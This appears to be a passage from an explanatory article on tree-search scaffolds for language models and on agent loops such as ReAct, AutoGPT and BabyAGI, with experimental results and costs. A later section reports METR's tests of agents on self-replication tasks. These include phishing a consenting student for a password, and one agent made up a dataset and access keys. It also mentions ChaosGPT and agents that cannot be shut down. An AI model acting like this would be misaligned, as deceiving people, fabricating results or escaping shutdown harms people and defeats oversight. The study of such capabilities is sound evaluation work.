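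With chain of thought, GPT-4 also wrote a plan before the passage, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of choosing among five plans and five passages. The experiment did not test the simpler method of writing five complete passages and voting once. When GPT-4 revised a single direct answer up to five times, the average score rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above tree search. Revising the passages from tree search raised their score to 7.91. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that revision made results worse on reasoning questions.

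### Backtracking through crosswords

Crosswords need a deeper search, because filling in a five-by-five grid can take ten steps. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 five clues across and five down for each of 20 puzzles. They used depth-first search with a limit of 100 steps and did not let new words change letters already in the grid.

At each state, the scaffold works out which letters the crossing words have fixed and includes them with the remaining clues. It asks five times for words to fill in next, along with the model's confidence in each, and combines the replies into a ranked list. The evaluator then checks whether each open clue still has a possible answer. In one case, the model had filled the top two rows with "tasks" and "motor", so the first word down had to begin with "tm". The clue for that word was "To heap". No English word fits, so the program should abandon this state and try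 something other than "tasks". (The answer is presumably "amass".)

The researchers counted correct letters, words and whole puzzles, and reran the search with parts removed.

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search, best state picked with the answer key | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
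| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

With only 20 puzzles, each one counts for five percentage points in the last column, so the word scores are the better guide. Without backtracking, the word score falls from 60% to 20%, close to the chain-of-thought score. But that version ran for at most 20 steps instead of 100 and could overwrite earlier words, so the drop isn't due only to the loss of backtracking.

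Removing pruning lowered performance less, and pruning did harm as well as good. The search without pruning reached the correct solution to four puzzles, although it submitted only one of them as its final answer. The normal search could not solve three of those four within 100 steps. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct grids because it didn't recognise a rare word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

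Such mistakes are serious because one "impossible" verdict on an open clue prunes the whole branch. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 5% of clues that have an answer, and its errors are independent. A correct state with eight open clues would then survive the check only 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%, of the time.

The program also sometimes chose the wrong final answer. When the search ended, it submitted the state in which it had filled in the most clues. It found the full solution to seven of the 20 puzzles during the search, but submitted it for only four.

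### Later search designs

Older search algorithms can offer guarantees that Tree of Thoughts can't. For example, A\* ranks each state by the path cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and it is certain to find the lowest-cost solution if the estimate is never too high. Tree of Thoughts relies on a language model's ratings, such as "sure" or "maybe", which are guesses about success with no such limit on their errors.

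Sharon compared a dozen designs, including the three by Yao and colleagues, and found none that calculated its estimates from an explicit model of the problem. Some run a program or evaluate an equation to check a finished answer, but all rely on a trained model to judge unfinished ones. Sharon also found that designers tend to compare many partial solutions side by side for short problems such as the Game of 24. For longer problems, such as programming tasks, they usually follow one path to the end before comparing it with others.

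Several later designs use Monte Carlo tree search, which completes a path, scores the result and uses that score to decide where to explore next. It can also return to the same state and draw new candidates, which is useful with a language model because a second request may produce a move that the first did not.

### Costs and limits

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that Tree of Thoughts needs a lot of computing power each time it runs. Yao and colleagues estimate that it can generate 5 to 100 times as many tokens as chain of thought. A creative-writing passage cost 32 cents with Tree of Thoughts and 7 cents with chain of thought. The main experiments on that task and the Game of 24 cost about $106 in total.

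The Tree of Thoughts paper's cost figures for the Game of 24 are hard to interpret. It reports that tree search cost 74 cents per game and 100 chains cost 47 cents, even though tree search generated fewer tokens (5,500 against 6,700). The paper's other figures imply prices of about 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens, at which tree search should have cost about 37 cents. The 1,400 prompt tokens reported for tree search also look too few for dozens of separate calls, each with its own instructions, so the error may be in the token counts. Depending on which figures are right, tree search cost either about 20% less than 100 chains or almost 60% more, which matters for any comparison at equal budget.

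The tasks are also narrow. An ordinary program can solve the Game of 24 by trying every sequence of three operations, of which there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888. The researchers acknowledge that specialised software can also solve crosswords. They chose these tasks to find out what a general model could do with its own proposals and judgements. A method that works on small puzzles with clear rules may not do as well on problems where nobody can say what a good intermediate step looks like.

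A developer also has to adapt the scaffold to each kind of problem. According to the project's documentation, this means writing new code and prompts, and choosing between sampling and proposing and between values and votes. Yao and colleagues did write a generic version, which samples five strategies, votes for one, then samples five solutions based on it and votes again. They tested it on 100 questions from each of two existing tests. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, GPT-4 scored 90% with the generic tree and 86% with chain of thought. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 83% and 82% respectively. The researchers explain that GPT-4 was already good at such tasks and that its main difficulty on StrategyQA was missing knowledge, which searching through its own thoughts cannot supply. They recommend tree search for problems that need deliberate reasoning and on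 which chain of thought performs poorly.

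## When tree search is worth its cost

Tree of Thoughts solved far more Game of 24 puzzles than chain of thought, but it needed dozens of model calls for each one. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile on other problems depends mostly on how often the evaluator is right.

### How evaluator errors add up

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate solutions to a hard problem, and 50 of them are right. The evaluator accepts 90% of the right ones, or 45. If it also accepts 10% of the 950 wrong ones, or 95, only 32% of the accepted candidates are right. If it accepts just 1% of the wrong ones, nine or ten, that share rises to 83%.

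More generally, let *r* be the share of candidates that are right, *a* the fraction of right candidates that the evaluator accepts, and *b* the fraction of wrong ones it accepts. The chance that an accepted candidate is right is

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

On hard problems *r* is small, so *b* matters most. Writing 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 doesn't change the 32%. Requiring each candidate to pass two independent checks would raise it to 81%, but two calls to the same model will often make the same mistake.

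GPT-4 was a much worse evaluator than either one in this example. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) had it judge its own answers to five sets of questions with a yes or no. The first two columns of figures come from their results, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right before judging | Share right among accepted |
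|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99% | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 91% | 54% | 55% | 67% |
| TheoremQA (university maths) | 95% | 77% | 44% | 49% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 99% | 97% | 67% | 67% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 99% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

GPT-4 accepted nearly every candidate, so its approval carried little information except on MATH. Even with its MATH error rates, if 5% of all candidates were correct, only 8% of the accepted ones would be. Its judgements were also less reliable on harder problems, where search would be most useful. This was a 2023 model giving one-word verdicts, and newer models may judge much better.

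For some tasks, ordinary code can do part of the judging. Sharon separates evaluation, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, from the goal test, which determines whether a finished one is valid. Running a program's tests can provide a reliable goal test even when nobody can tell whether the program's first ten lines are promising.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, looked for the point at which tree search starts to pay. They used CodeLlama-13B, a small programming model, to write database queries and short Python programs that solve GSM8K problems. They then compared three ways of combining it with an evaluator:

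- Re-ranking writes several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction also starts with complete programs, then revises the best one for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds a program one line or clause at a time. To score a partial program, it has the model finish it several times and takes the best score among the results.

The first experiment used a simulated evaluator that had access to the right answer but reversed its score at random a set fraction of the time. When the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat them.

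On the maths problems, an evaluator with 90% accuracy accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones, like the weaker evaluator in the example above. That was good enough because these problems were easier. CodeLlama solved about 39% of them in one attempt, and if 39% of candidates are correct, about 85% of those the evaluator accepts will be correct. The 90% threshold therefore applies to problems of roughly this difficulty, and harder ones would need a better evaluator.

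Chen and colleagues then tested real models as evaluators by giving them pairs of programs, one right and one wrong. GPT-4-Turbo scored the right one higher in about 76% of the database pairs and 94% of the maths pairs. GPT-3.5 did so in between 64% and 72%. The researchers examined 50 mistakes by a weaker evaluator, and in half of them it had preferred a query that would not run. They added code that ran every program, rejected those that failed and showed the evaluator the output of the rest. This raised GPT-3.5 to about 90% on the database pairs, but only to 77% on maths.

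The table shows the percentage of problems solved with these improved evaluators and with a perfect one. Spider and Bird are the two sets of database questions.

| Task | Evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Fine-tuned CodeLlama | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Spider | Perfect | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | Fine-tuned CodeLlama | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
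| Bird | Perfect | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K | Perfect | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

With real evaluators, neither of the more complex methods beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin. Tree search was also so slow that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 maths problems. On Bird, with the fine-tuned evaluator, it averaged 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for re-ranking. In at least half of the cases where re-ranking succeeded and tree search failed, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a right one.

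GPT-4-Turbo was the best evaluator in the study. On maths, it chose correctly between two programs more than 90% of the time, although this is a different test from accepting or rejecting a single program. Chen and colleagues left it out of the full runs because it cost too much. Their results therefore count against tree search with cheap evaluators, but don't settle whether tree search would have been worth its cost with the best evaluator available at the time.

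### Comparing methods at the same budget

Almost any method that makes 20 model calls will look good next to one that makes a single call. Wang and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal budgets, with at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. They tested self-consistency, their baseline, against multi-agent debate and Reflexion, in which the model writes a reflection on a failed attempt before trying again.

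Self-consistency generally beat debate and Reflexion on four of the five question sets and did about as well on HotpotQA. In the debate, six copies of the model first answered separately, as in self-consistency with six samples. They then read one another's answers, after which their answers became more alike, so each further call added less. Reflexion was usually the weakest of the three. It beat self-consistency by a wide margin only when the code used the answer key to stop it at a correct answer. Huang and colleagues found that earlier reports of self-correction relied on the same kind of help.

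Tree search did better, at least on the Game of 24. Wang and colleagues reran it on the 100 games that Yao and colleagues had used.

| Method | First choice right | Any final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, GPT-4 in both roles | 74% | 76% |
| Tree search, GPT-4 proposes and GPT-3.5 evaluates | 68% | 72% |
| Tree search, GPT-3.5 proposes and GPT-4 evaluates | 30% | 38% |
| Tree search, GPT-3.5 in both roles | 25% | 35% |
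| Tree search, GPT-4 proposes and the code prunes at random | 0% | 4% |
| 100 chains, GPT-4 | 17% | 56% |
| 100 chains, GPT-3.5 | 4% | 46% |

With GPT-4, tree search did clearly better, and sampling more chains would not have closed the gap because their score levelled off early. With GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues write that tree search fell well behind self-consistency, but their figures support this only when a game counts as solved if any of the final answers is right. When each method is limited to one answer, tree search solves 25% of games and self-consistency 4%. A developer using GPT-3.5 would therefore do better with 100 chains if a few lines of code can check every equation, and with tree search otherwise.

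Wang and colleagues also separated the cost of proposing moves from the cost of evaluating them. With GPT-4 in both roles, 100 games cost $159.87, or about $1.60 each, more than twice the 74 cents that Yao and colleagues reported. Switching to GPT-3.5 as the evaluator cut the total to $33.53, so GPT-4's evaluations had accounted for at least 79% of the cost. They raised the number of games solved on the first choice only from 68 to 74, at about $21 for each extra game.

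The search solved nothing when the code pruned at random, so it still needs some real evaluation. But as in Yao and colleagues' test, the expensive model helped far more when it proposed steps than when it evaluated them. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests using roughly 20–30% of the computation for evaluation.

Wei and colleagues report that tree search often brings gains of 10–40% in maths and programming, where a checker or a set of tests can verify the finished answer. The baseline is a single answer from the model, so the gains partly reflect the larger budget. On open-ended tasks without such a check, they find little improvement. With a poor evaluator, a longer search can lower accuracy, because each new candidate is another chance to find a wrong answer that scores well. For easy questions, or where checking uses up most of the budget,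 Wei and colleagues recommend re-ranking or a small majority vote instead.

### When a larger budget stops helping

Some searches cannot use a larger budget when given one. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran two recent methods on problems from GSM8K and the harder 500-problem set Math500. They used Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 generated tokens per problem.

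The first method, DPTS, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It has to complete several paths before its scores are very informative, and on a small token budget it often ran out before finishing one. The second, SSDP, saves tokens by merging similar branches. It turns each new step into a vector, and if the vectors for two alternatives at the same point have a cosine similarity above 0.75, it keeps one alternative and permanently discards the unexplored continuations of the other.

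The table shows how often each method produced any complete answer, right or wrong.

| Problems and model | DPTS, 3,000 tokens | DPTS, 10,000 tokens | SSDP, 3,000 tokens | SSDP, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500, 3B | 29.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| Math500, 8B | 26.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 50.0% | 69.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K, 8B | 67.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 93.6% |

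With the smaller model on Math500, DPTS's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5% as the token budget grew. SSDP found answers faster on Math500, but it used about 2,000 tokens per problem on average whether it had 3,000 available or 10,000.

SSDP stopped because it had no partial solutions left to extend. Merging had removed the alternatives, and SSDP cannot restore them. With the smaller model on GSM8K, the search ended this way on 1,308 of 1,319 problems at the lowest budget, and accuracy stayed between about 23% and 25% at every budget. With the larger model, SSDP scored about 57% on the same problems.

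Mahila and colleagues think the smaller model's vectors lie closer together, so a threshold of 0.75 merges steps that contain different ideas. This fits the results, but they did not vary the threshold to test it. They propose pruning heavily at first, to get an answer quickly, and then pruning less if there is budget left. The experiment did not include self-consistency, so we can't tell whether either search was a better use of 10,000 tokens than a majority vote.

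### Search inside reasoning models

A reasoning model can do much of this work in a single call. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might write "4 + 9 = 13", work out that 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24, and go back to try 13 − 9. Because the model proposes moves, judges them and backtracks on its own, the developer doesn't have to write an evaluation prompt or choose a search algorithm.

In a scaffolded search, as Wei and colleagues explain, a score guides the work on one problem and leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses a reward to change the model's weights, which affects how it approaches later problems. Developers can combine the two by running a search and training a model on the successful paths.

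*TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) compares several ways of teaching search to Llama-3-8B, a small model that does not reason at length by default. The model solved 17% of Game of 24 puzzles when trained only on correct solutions, and 47% when trained on whole searches, including the dead ends, written out as one long text.

Their own method solved every game. It also trains the model on whole searches, but has it mark each move as a dead end, a solution or a branch worth extending. Code then splits the promising branches into separate contexts, so the model does not have to read failed attempts from elsewhere in the tree. An ordinary reasoning model keeps its abandoned ideas in context while it works on new ones.

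For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts around the model trained only on correct solutions. It solved 32% of games, even though they counted a game as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. This suggests that training a model to search can work better than adding a search scaffold, but the Game of 24 is a favourable case because a program can generate complete search trees to train on. On GSM8K, where the researchers had to build the trees from a model's own attempts, their method scored 61.6%, compared with 55.8% for training on correct solutions alone and 62.3% for Tree of Thoughts with 100 attempts.

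Reinforcement learning reached only 15% on the Game of 24 in this study. The result comes from one small model trained on fewer than 10,000 examples per task, so it is weak evidence of what large developers achieve with the same technique.

Moving the search into the model doesn't solve the evaluator problem. The model still has to recognise when its reasoning has gone wrong, and it may follow a bad idea for a long time. Outside code can restart the model with an empty context, give the problem to a different model, or run a program and check the output.

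### What outside search still adds

These options made a large difference on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. On 3 February 2026, a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had the highest verified score, 72.9%.

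*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) uses "search" for a method that evaluates only complete solutions and has no tree. The scaffold collects up to 29 solutions from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some calls present the grids as text, some present them as an image, and others ask for a program that performs the transformation. Three more calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges, each reading all the candidates and their reasoning and picking the best two. The code then combines the rankings into two final guesses.

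On its own, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 52.9% and cost $1.90 per puzzle. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher but cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much. Part of that cost probably came from repeating failed requests, and a run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per puzzle.

The public run also shows where the gains came from. It involved 167 test grids, because some puzzles have more than one.

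| Outcome | Grids |
|---|---|
| At least one candidate was right | 144 |
| A majority vote would have solved | 120 |
| The full system solved | 128 |

The judges solved eight more grids than a vote would have, for 13% of the total cost. On seven of those, the right answer was among the candidates, but too few had it to win a vote. In one puzzle, 12 candidates gave one wrong grid, eight gave another, and only one was right. The candidates differed only in what happens at the edge of the grid, so the judges used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. On the eighth, every candidate was wrong, but a judge combined parts of several into a correct answer.

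The judges also passed over a correct answer on 17 grids. In several of these, the test grid introduced something the examples had not covered, such as walls that block flowing water, and the judges chose the majority answer, which ignored it. These counts come from a single run on puzzles that Land had used to tune the system, so another run could give different counts. The verified score of 72.9% came from non-public puzzles.

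The scaffold saves computation with a stopping rule. If the first eight candidates largely agree, it skips the rest and goes straight to the judges. It did this for 37 of the public grids and got 36 of them right, which left most of the budget for puzzles where the models disagreed.

Land submitted the system in December 2025. By the time the paper appeared in February, newer models had closed part of the gap on their own at a fraction of the cost. Land expects the same design to score higher with stronger models, but expects its lead over the best of those models to shrink.

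## How AutoGPT and later agents work

A tree search changes nothing outside the scaffold until the search is over, so dropping a bad move wastes only computing time. An agent opens pages, writes files and sends messages as it works, and it often can't undo a step. The loop behind most such agents is about half a year older than AutoGPT.

### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reason" and "act", combined reasoning in words with choosing actions, two abilities that researchers had mostly studied separately. It adds written reasoning to the loop from the library example, so the model reasons about each result, or observation, before it acts again.

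At step *t*, the model's context is everything that has happened so far:

*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The model chooses its next action with probability π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *c*<sub>*t*</sub>). ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is any text at all. Writing a piece of text from *L* has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, so the model has its own reasoning in front of it when it next acts. The paper calls such a text a "thought", although, unlike a thought in Tree of Thoughts, it does not compete with alternatives.

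For questions about facts, the researchers gave the model three actions. `search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` submitted an answer. They used PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training, and put a few worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

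| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with self-consistency if it finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, with ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain of thought, even though it could look things up. The researchers read 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. The best results came from using one method as a fallback for the other.

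ReAct helped more on tasks that need many actions. In ALFWorld, a set of text games about household chores, it completed 71% of 134 games with the best of six prompts and an average of 57% across all six, compared with 45% at best for acting without reasoning. On WebShop, a simulated shop tested with 500 instructions, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 30% for acting without reasoning and about 60% for expert humans.

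*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its experiments, performance on tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the test problem, not on alternating reasoning with action. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but it matters less for the loop itself, which developers kept after they stopped relying on worked examples. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, still describes the loop in the same terms, with all earlier actions and observations in the context.

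### AutoGPT's first version

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. It soon topped GitHub's list of trending projects. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program did the remaining work. Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT* describes the project's own example, Chef-GPT, whose goals were to invent a recipe for an upcoming event such as Easter and save it to a file.

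A programmer with the username stevenic reconstructed Auto-GPT's main prompt and ran it by hand through GPT-4. His post on OpenAI's community forum, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, reproduces the version for "Story-GPT", whose goal was to write a short story about flowers. The prompt gives the model's role and goals, then a list of constraints. One constraint is that the model gets no help from the user. Another is that its short-term memory is limited to 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files. The prompt then lists 20 commands with their arguments, including `google`, `browse_website`, `write_to_file`, `start_agent`, `send_tweet`, `do_nothing` and `task_complete`. It also includes instructions to criticise its own behaviour and to remember that every command has a cost.

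The model had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. If the goal were to research the market for insulated lunch boxes, its first reply might look like this:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need to know which lunch boxes sell well.",
    "reasoning": "I can't compare products until I have a list.",
    "plan": "- find five products\n- compare prices\n- save a report",
    "criticism": "I should not rely on a single website.",
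    "speak": "I'll start by searching for popular lunch boxes."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "best insulated lunch boxes"}
  }
}
```

The command comes last, so everything above it works as a chain of thought. stevenic found that removing the "reasoning" field caused problems, but he doubted that "criticism" was necessary.

AutoGPT then read the command and, by default, waited for permission to run it. According to *Auto GPT*, a GitHub copy of the project with early instructions, the user could type "y" to approve one command, "y -10" to approve the next ten, or "n" to quit, or could reply with feedback. In continuous mode, the program ran every command without waiting for approval. One early user set up an agent named ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity.

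After each command, AutoGPT saved the model's reply and the result as text. In an illustrated explanation, Grootendorst divides the next prompt into the standing instructions, a summary of past actions and a request for the next command. On the first round there are no past actions, so the summary reads only "I was created".

stevenic found several faults in this design. Each reply entered the prompt twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history, which wasted scarce space. When the main agent started a second one to think up stories, the program didn't pass on what the first had learned about the meanings of flowers. And when it had to choose among eight rated story ideas, the model wrote a whole program to find the highest rating, although it could have read the answer off the list. stevenic saw no reason for the extra agents, since none of them made a decision that the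 main model couldn't make. Removing them from his own version cut the number of model calls roughly in half.

### BabyAGI's task queue

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, had GPT-4 write the code for BabyAGI and published it on 2 April 2023. The program keeps an explicit list of tasks. In each round, one model call carries out the first task, another reads the result and adds new tasks, and a third sorts the list by priority. The program saves the results in a vector store and retrieves related ones for later tasks.

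AutoGPT's model rewrote its plan at every step as part of its reply. BabyAGI stores its task list as data in the program, so the list survives even if the history no longer fits in the prompt. But the agent may never finish the list. If every finished task leads to two new ones, the list grows by one each round, and an agent that starts with one task has 51 left after 50 rounds. It can work through all 50 rounds without getting any closer to the user's goal.

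### A run that repeats itself

Suppose the lunch-box agent has to find five competing products with prices and save them to a file. The standing instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each step adds another 1,000. The cheaper version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. With room set aside for the reply, the prompt can hold the instructions and the last six steps.

| Step | Command | Result |
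|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "best insulated lunch boxes" | Ten links |
| 2 | Read the first page | Three products, two with prices |
| 3 | Write to `lunchboxes.txt` | The file now lists three products |
| 4–9 | Look for the missing price | Six failures |
| 10 | Search for "best insulated lunch boxes" | The same ten links |
| 11 | Read the first page | The same three products |
| 12 | Write to `lunchboxes.txt` | The same list replaces the old one |

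At step 10, the prompt contains only the goals and the six failures. The search, the page and the file have dropped out. Nothing in the prompt shows that a file exists, so starting over is a sensible choice. The model then finds the price missing again and searches for it from step 13 to step 18. At step 19 the prompt is almost the same as at step 10, and at a low temperature the model will write almost the same command. Self-criticism can't break the cycle, because the model writes its criticism from the same incomplete prompt.

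The program could retrieve step 3 from a vector store, but only if it searches for the right thing. If it uses the latest steps as its query, the most similar records will be other failed attempts to find a price.

Agents can also loop without forgetting earlier steps. Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after seven steps on HotpotQA, and some runs were already repeating themselves with the whole history in the model's context. They suspected that always choosing the most probable token was partly responsible. Once an action appears three times in the history, the model is likely to generate it again.

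### What fifty steps cost

In 2023, GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens. For 50 steps with 7,000 tokens of input and 500 of output each, the bill is

50 × (7 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06) = 50 × $0.24 = $12.

Most of that, $10.50, pays for input. The lunch-box agent's nine-step loop costs $2.16 each time round.

The bill would be higher if the agent kept its whole history. Let *b* be the length of the standing instructions and *d* the number of tokens that each step adds. The first call sends *b* tokens, the second *b* + *d*, the third *b* + 2*d*, and so on. Over *n* steps, the total input is

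*nb* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The second term makes the total grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. With *b* and *d* both at 1,000, a 50-step run sends 1.275 million tokens, which would have cost $38.25 at GPT-4's price, and a 100-step run sends 5.05 million, for $151.50. Cutting the prompt off at 7,000 tokens makes the cost grow in proportion to the number of steps, but the agent then loses the record of what it did earlier.

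### What early tests found

Users reported that agents repeated the same steps, pursued side issues and left tasks unfinished. Will Knight of *Wired* asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one. Avram Piltch of *Tom's Hardware* thought it might be "too autonomous to be useful" because it never asked what the user wanted. These were informal trials.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, ran a more careful study. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined how close agents were to surviving without human help by earning money, renting computers and installing copies of themselves. The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, using the same kind of loop as AutoGPT. Each agent attempted 12 tasks that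 they considered easier than surviving in the real world.

| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 of 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 of 4 |
| Find an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 of 4 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1 of 4 |
| Each of eight harder tasks | 0 of 4 |

In total, the agents succeeded in nine of 48 runs and partly succeeded in some others. The harder tasks included creating a Bitcoin wallet, setting up a language model on a rented server and tricking a consenting student into revealing a password.

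Many of the failures were strange by human standards. One agent, looking for the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, didn't scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait until the results were out. Another, asked to count the dogs in a photograph, set out to train its own image-recognition model and made up both the dataset and the access keys. One agent ended up in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't finish.

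Most of these agents had much larger context windows than the lunch-box agent, with 32,000 tokens for the released GPT-4 and 100,000 for Claude. The simplest scaffold dropped its earliest actions when the window filled up, but a larger window alone evidently did not stop the loops.

The agent in the password-stealing task took more than a hundred actions. It made its first serious mistake when it delegated the background research to a second agent without mentioning the student's university. The second agent researched a different person with the same name, and the main agent based its email on those findings. stevenic had noticed the same weakness in AutoGPT, where a new agent had only the information the old one gave it.

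Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to survive on their own, but they did not treat the scores as an upper limit. They had used publicly known techniques and no extra training, and they thought better prompts and scaffolds might reduce the agents' repetition and invented results. Each agent attempted each task only once, so chance could have changed the result on any single task. People watched every run and overrode the models' refusals so that the study would measure ability rather than willingness.

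### Predictions from April 2023

While AutoGPT was still new, Zvi Mowshowitz published a long list of predictions in *On AutoGPT* and expected to change his mind about many of them within weeks. He thought such agents would stay "severely limited" in the short term and that "overhyped" would fit. He expected the useful ones to do narrower jobs, use methods already known to work, and stop to ask a person for help. METR's results bear out his prediction about short-term limits. His prediction about useful agents resembles the advice Schluntz and Zhang gave developers at the end of 2024 to use the simplest design that might work.

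His guess about timing was less accurate. He expected agents to have real economic effects once they ran on a model at about the level of "GPT-4.5", or within roughly a year if that model took too long to arrive. The prominent coding agents arrived in 2025, about two years after he wrote. He was right that agents would improve greatly with the next generation of models, and that prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read, would become a major problem.

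Other predictions failed. Mowshowitz expected that by the end of 2023 people would release agents onto the internet that nobody could shut down. But an AutoGPT agent needed a paid OpenAI account for every step, so closing the account would stop it, and none of METR's agents could get a language model fully working on a rented server. He also expected virtual worlds full of AI characters to become the best-known use of virtual reality, but the agents that became prominent write software and operate computers.

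Mowshowitz also disagreed with the writer Sarah Constantin about whether a better AutoGPT would count as an agent at all. Constantin argued that a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and goals that stay fixed as its understanding changes. She did not expect either in the 2020s. Mowshowitz agreed that AutoGPT lacked stable goals, and called this "a key and perhaps fatal weakness", but he expected people to fix it by tinkering with the code around the model. In practice, his prediction has held up so far, since coding agents now keep to a task through long jobs. However, they do so partly by rereading notes and task lists, which is much less robust than what Constantin had in mind.

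### What changed by late 2026

The largest change since 2023 is in the models, which developers now train to work inside the loop.

Yao and colleagues found an early sign of how much this could help when they used 3,000 successful ReAct runs to train smaller versions of PaLM. The trained version with 8 billion weights did better on HotpotQA than the 62-billion version did with any of their prompting methods. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks with real tools and the reward depends on the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. This training gives the model practice in recovering from failed commands. It also teaches the model the format for tool calls, so the scaffold no longer needs emphatic instructions to produce valid JSON.

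Larger windows and compaction prevent much of the forgetting. A million-token window would hold nearly a thousand of the lunch-box agent's steps. If the history still grew too long, the scaffold could replace the first nine steps with a note that `lunchboxes.txt` lists three products and that six attempts to find the missing price had failed. With that note in its prompt, the agent would have little reason to start again. But a summary can omit something important, as the handbook chain's summary omitted the condition about written consent. Many agents therefore also keep plans and notes in files, which they can reread in full.

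Sub-agents are also back, mainly to save context space. A sub-agent works in its own context window and returns only a short report, so the pages it reads never enter the main agent's context. This also lowers the cost. At the lunch-box agent's rates, five sub-agents taking ten steps each send 275,000 input tokens in total, about a fifth of the 1.275 million sent by one agent that takes 50 steps and keeps everything. The main agent's own calls add a little to the sub-agents' total. A sub-agent with poor instructions can still research the wrong person.

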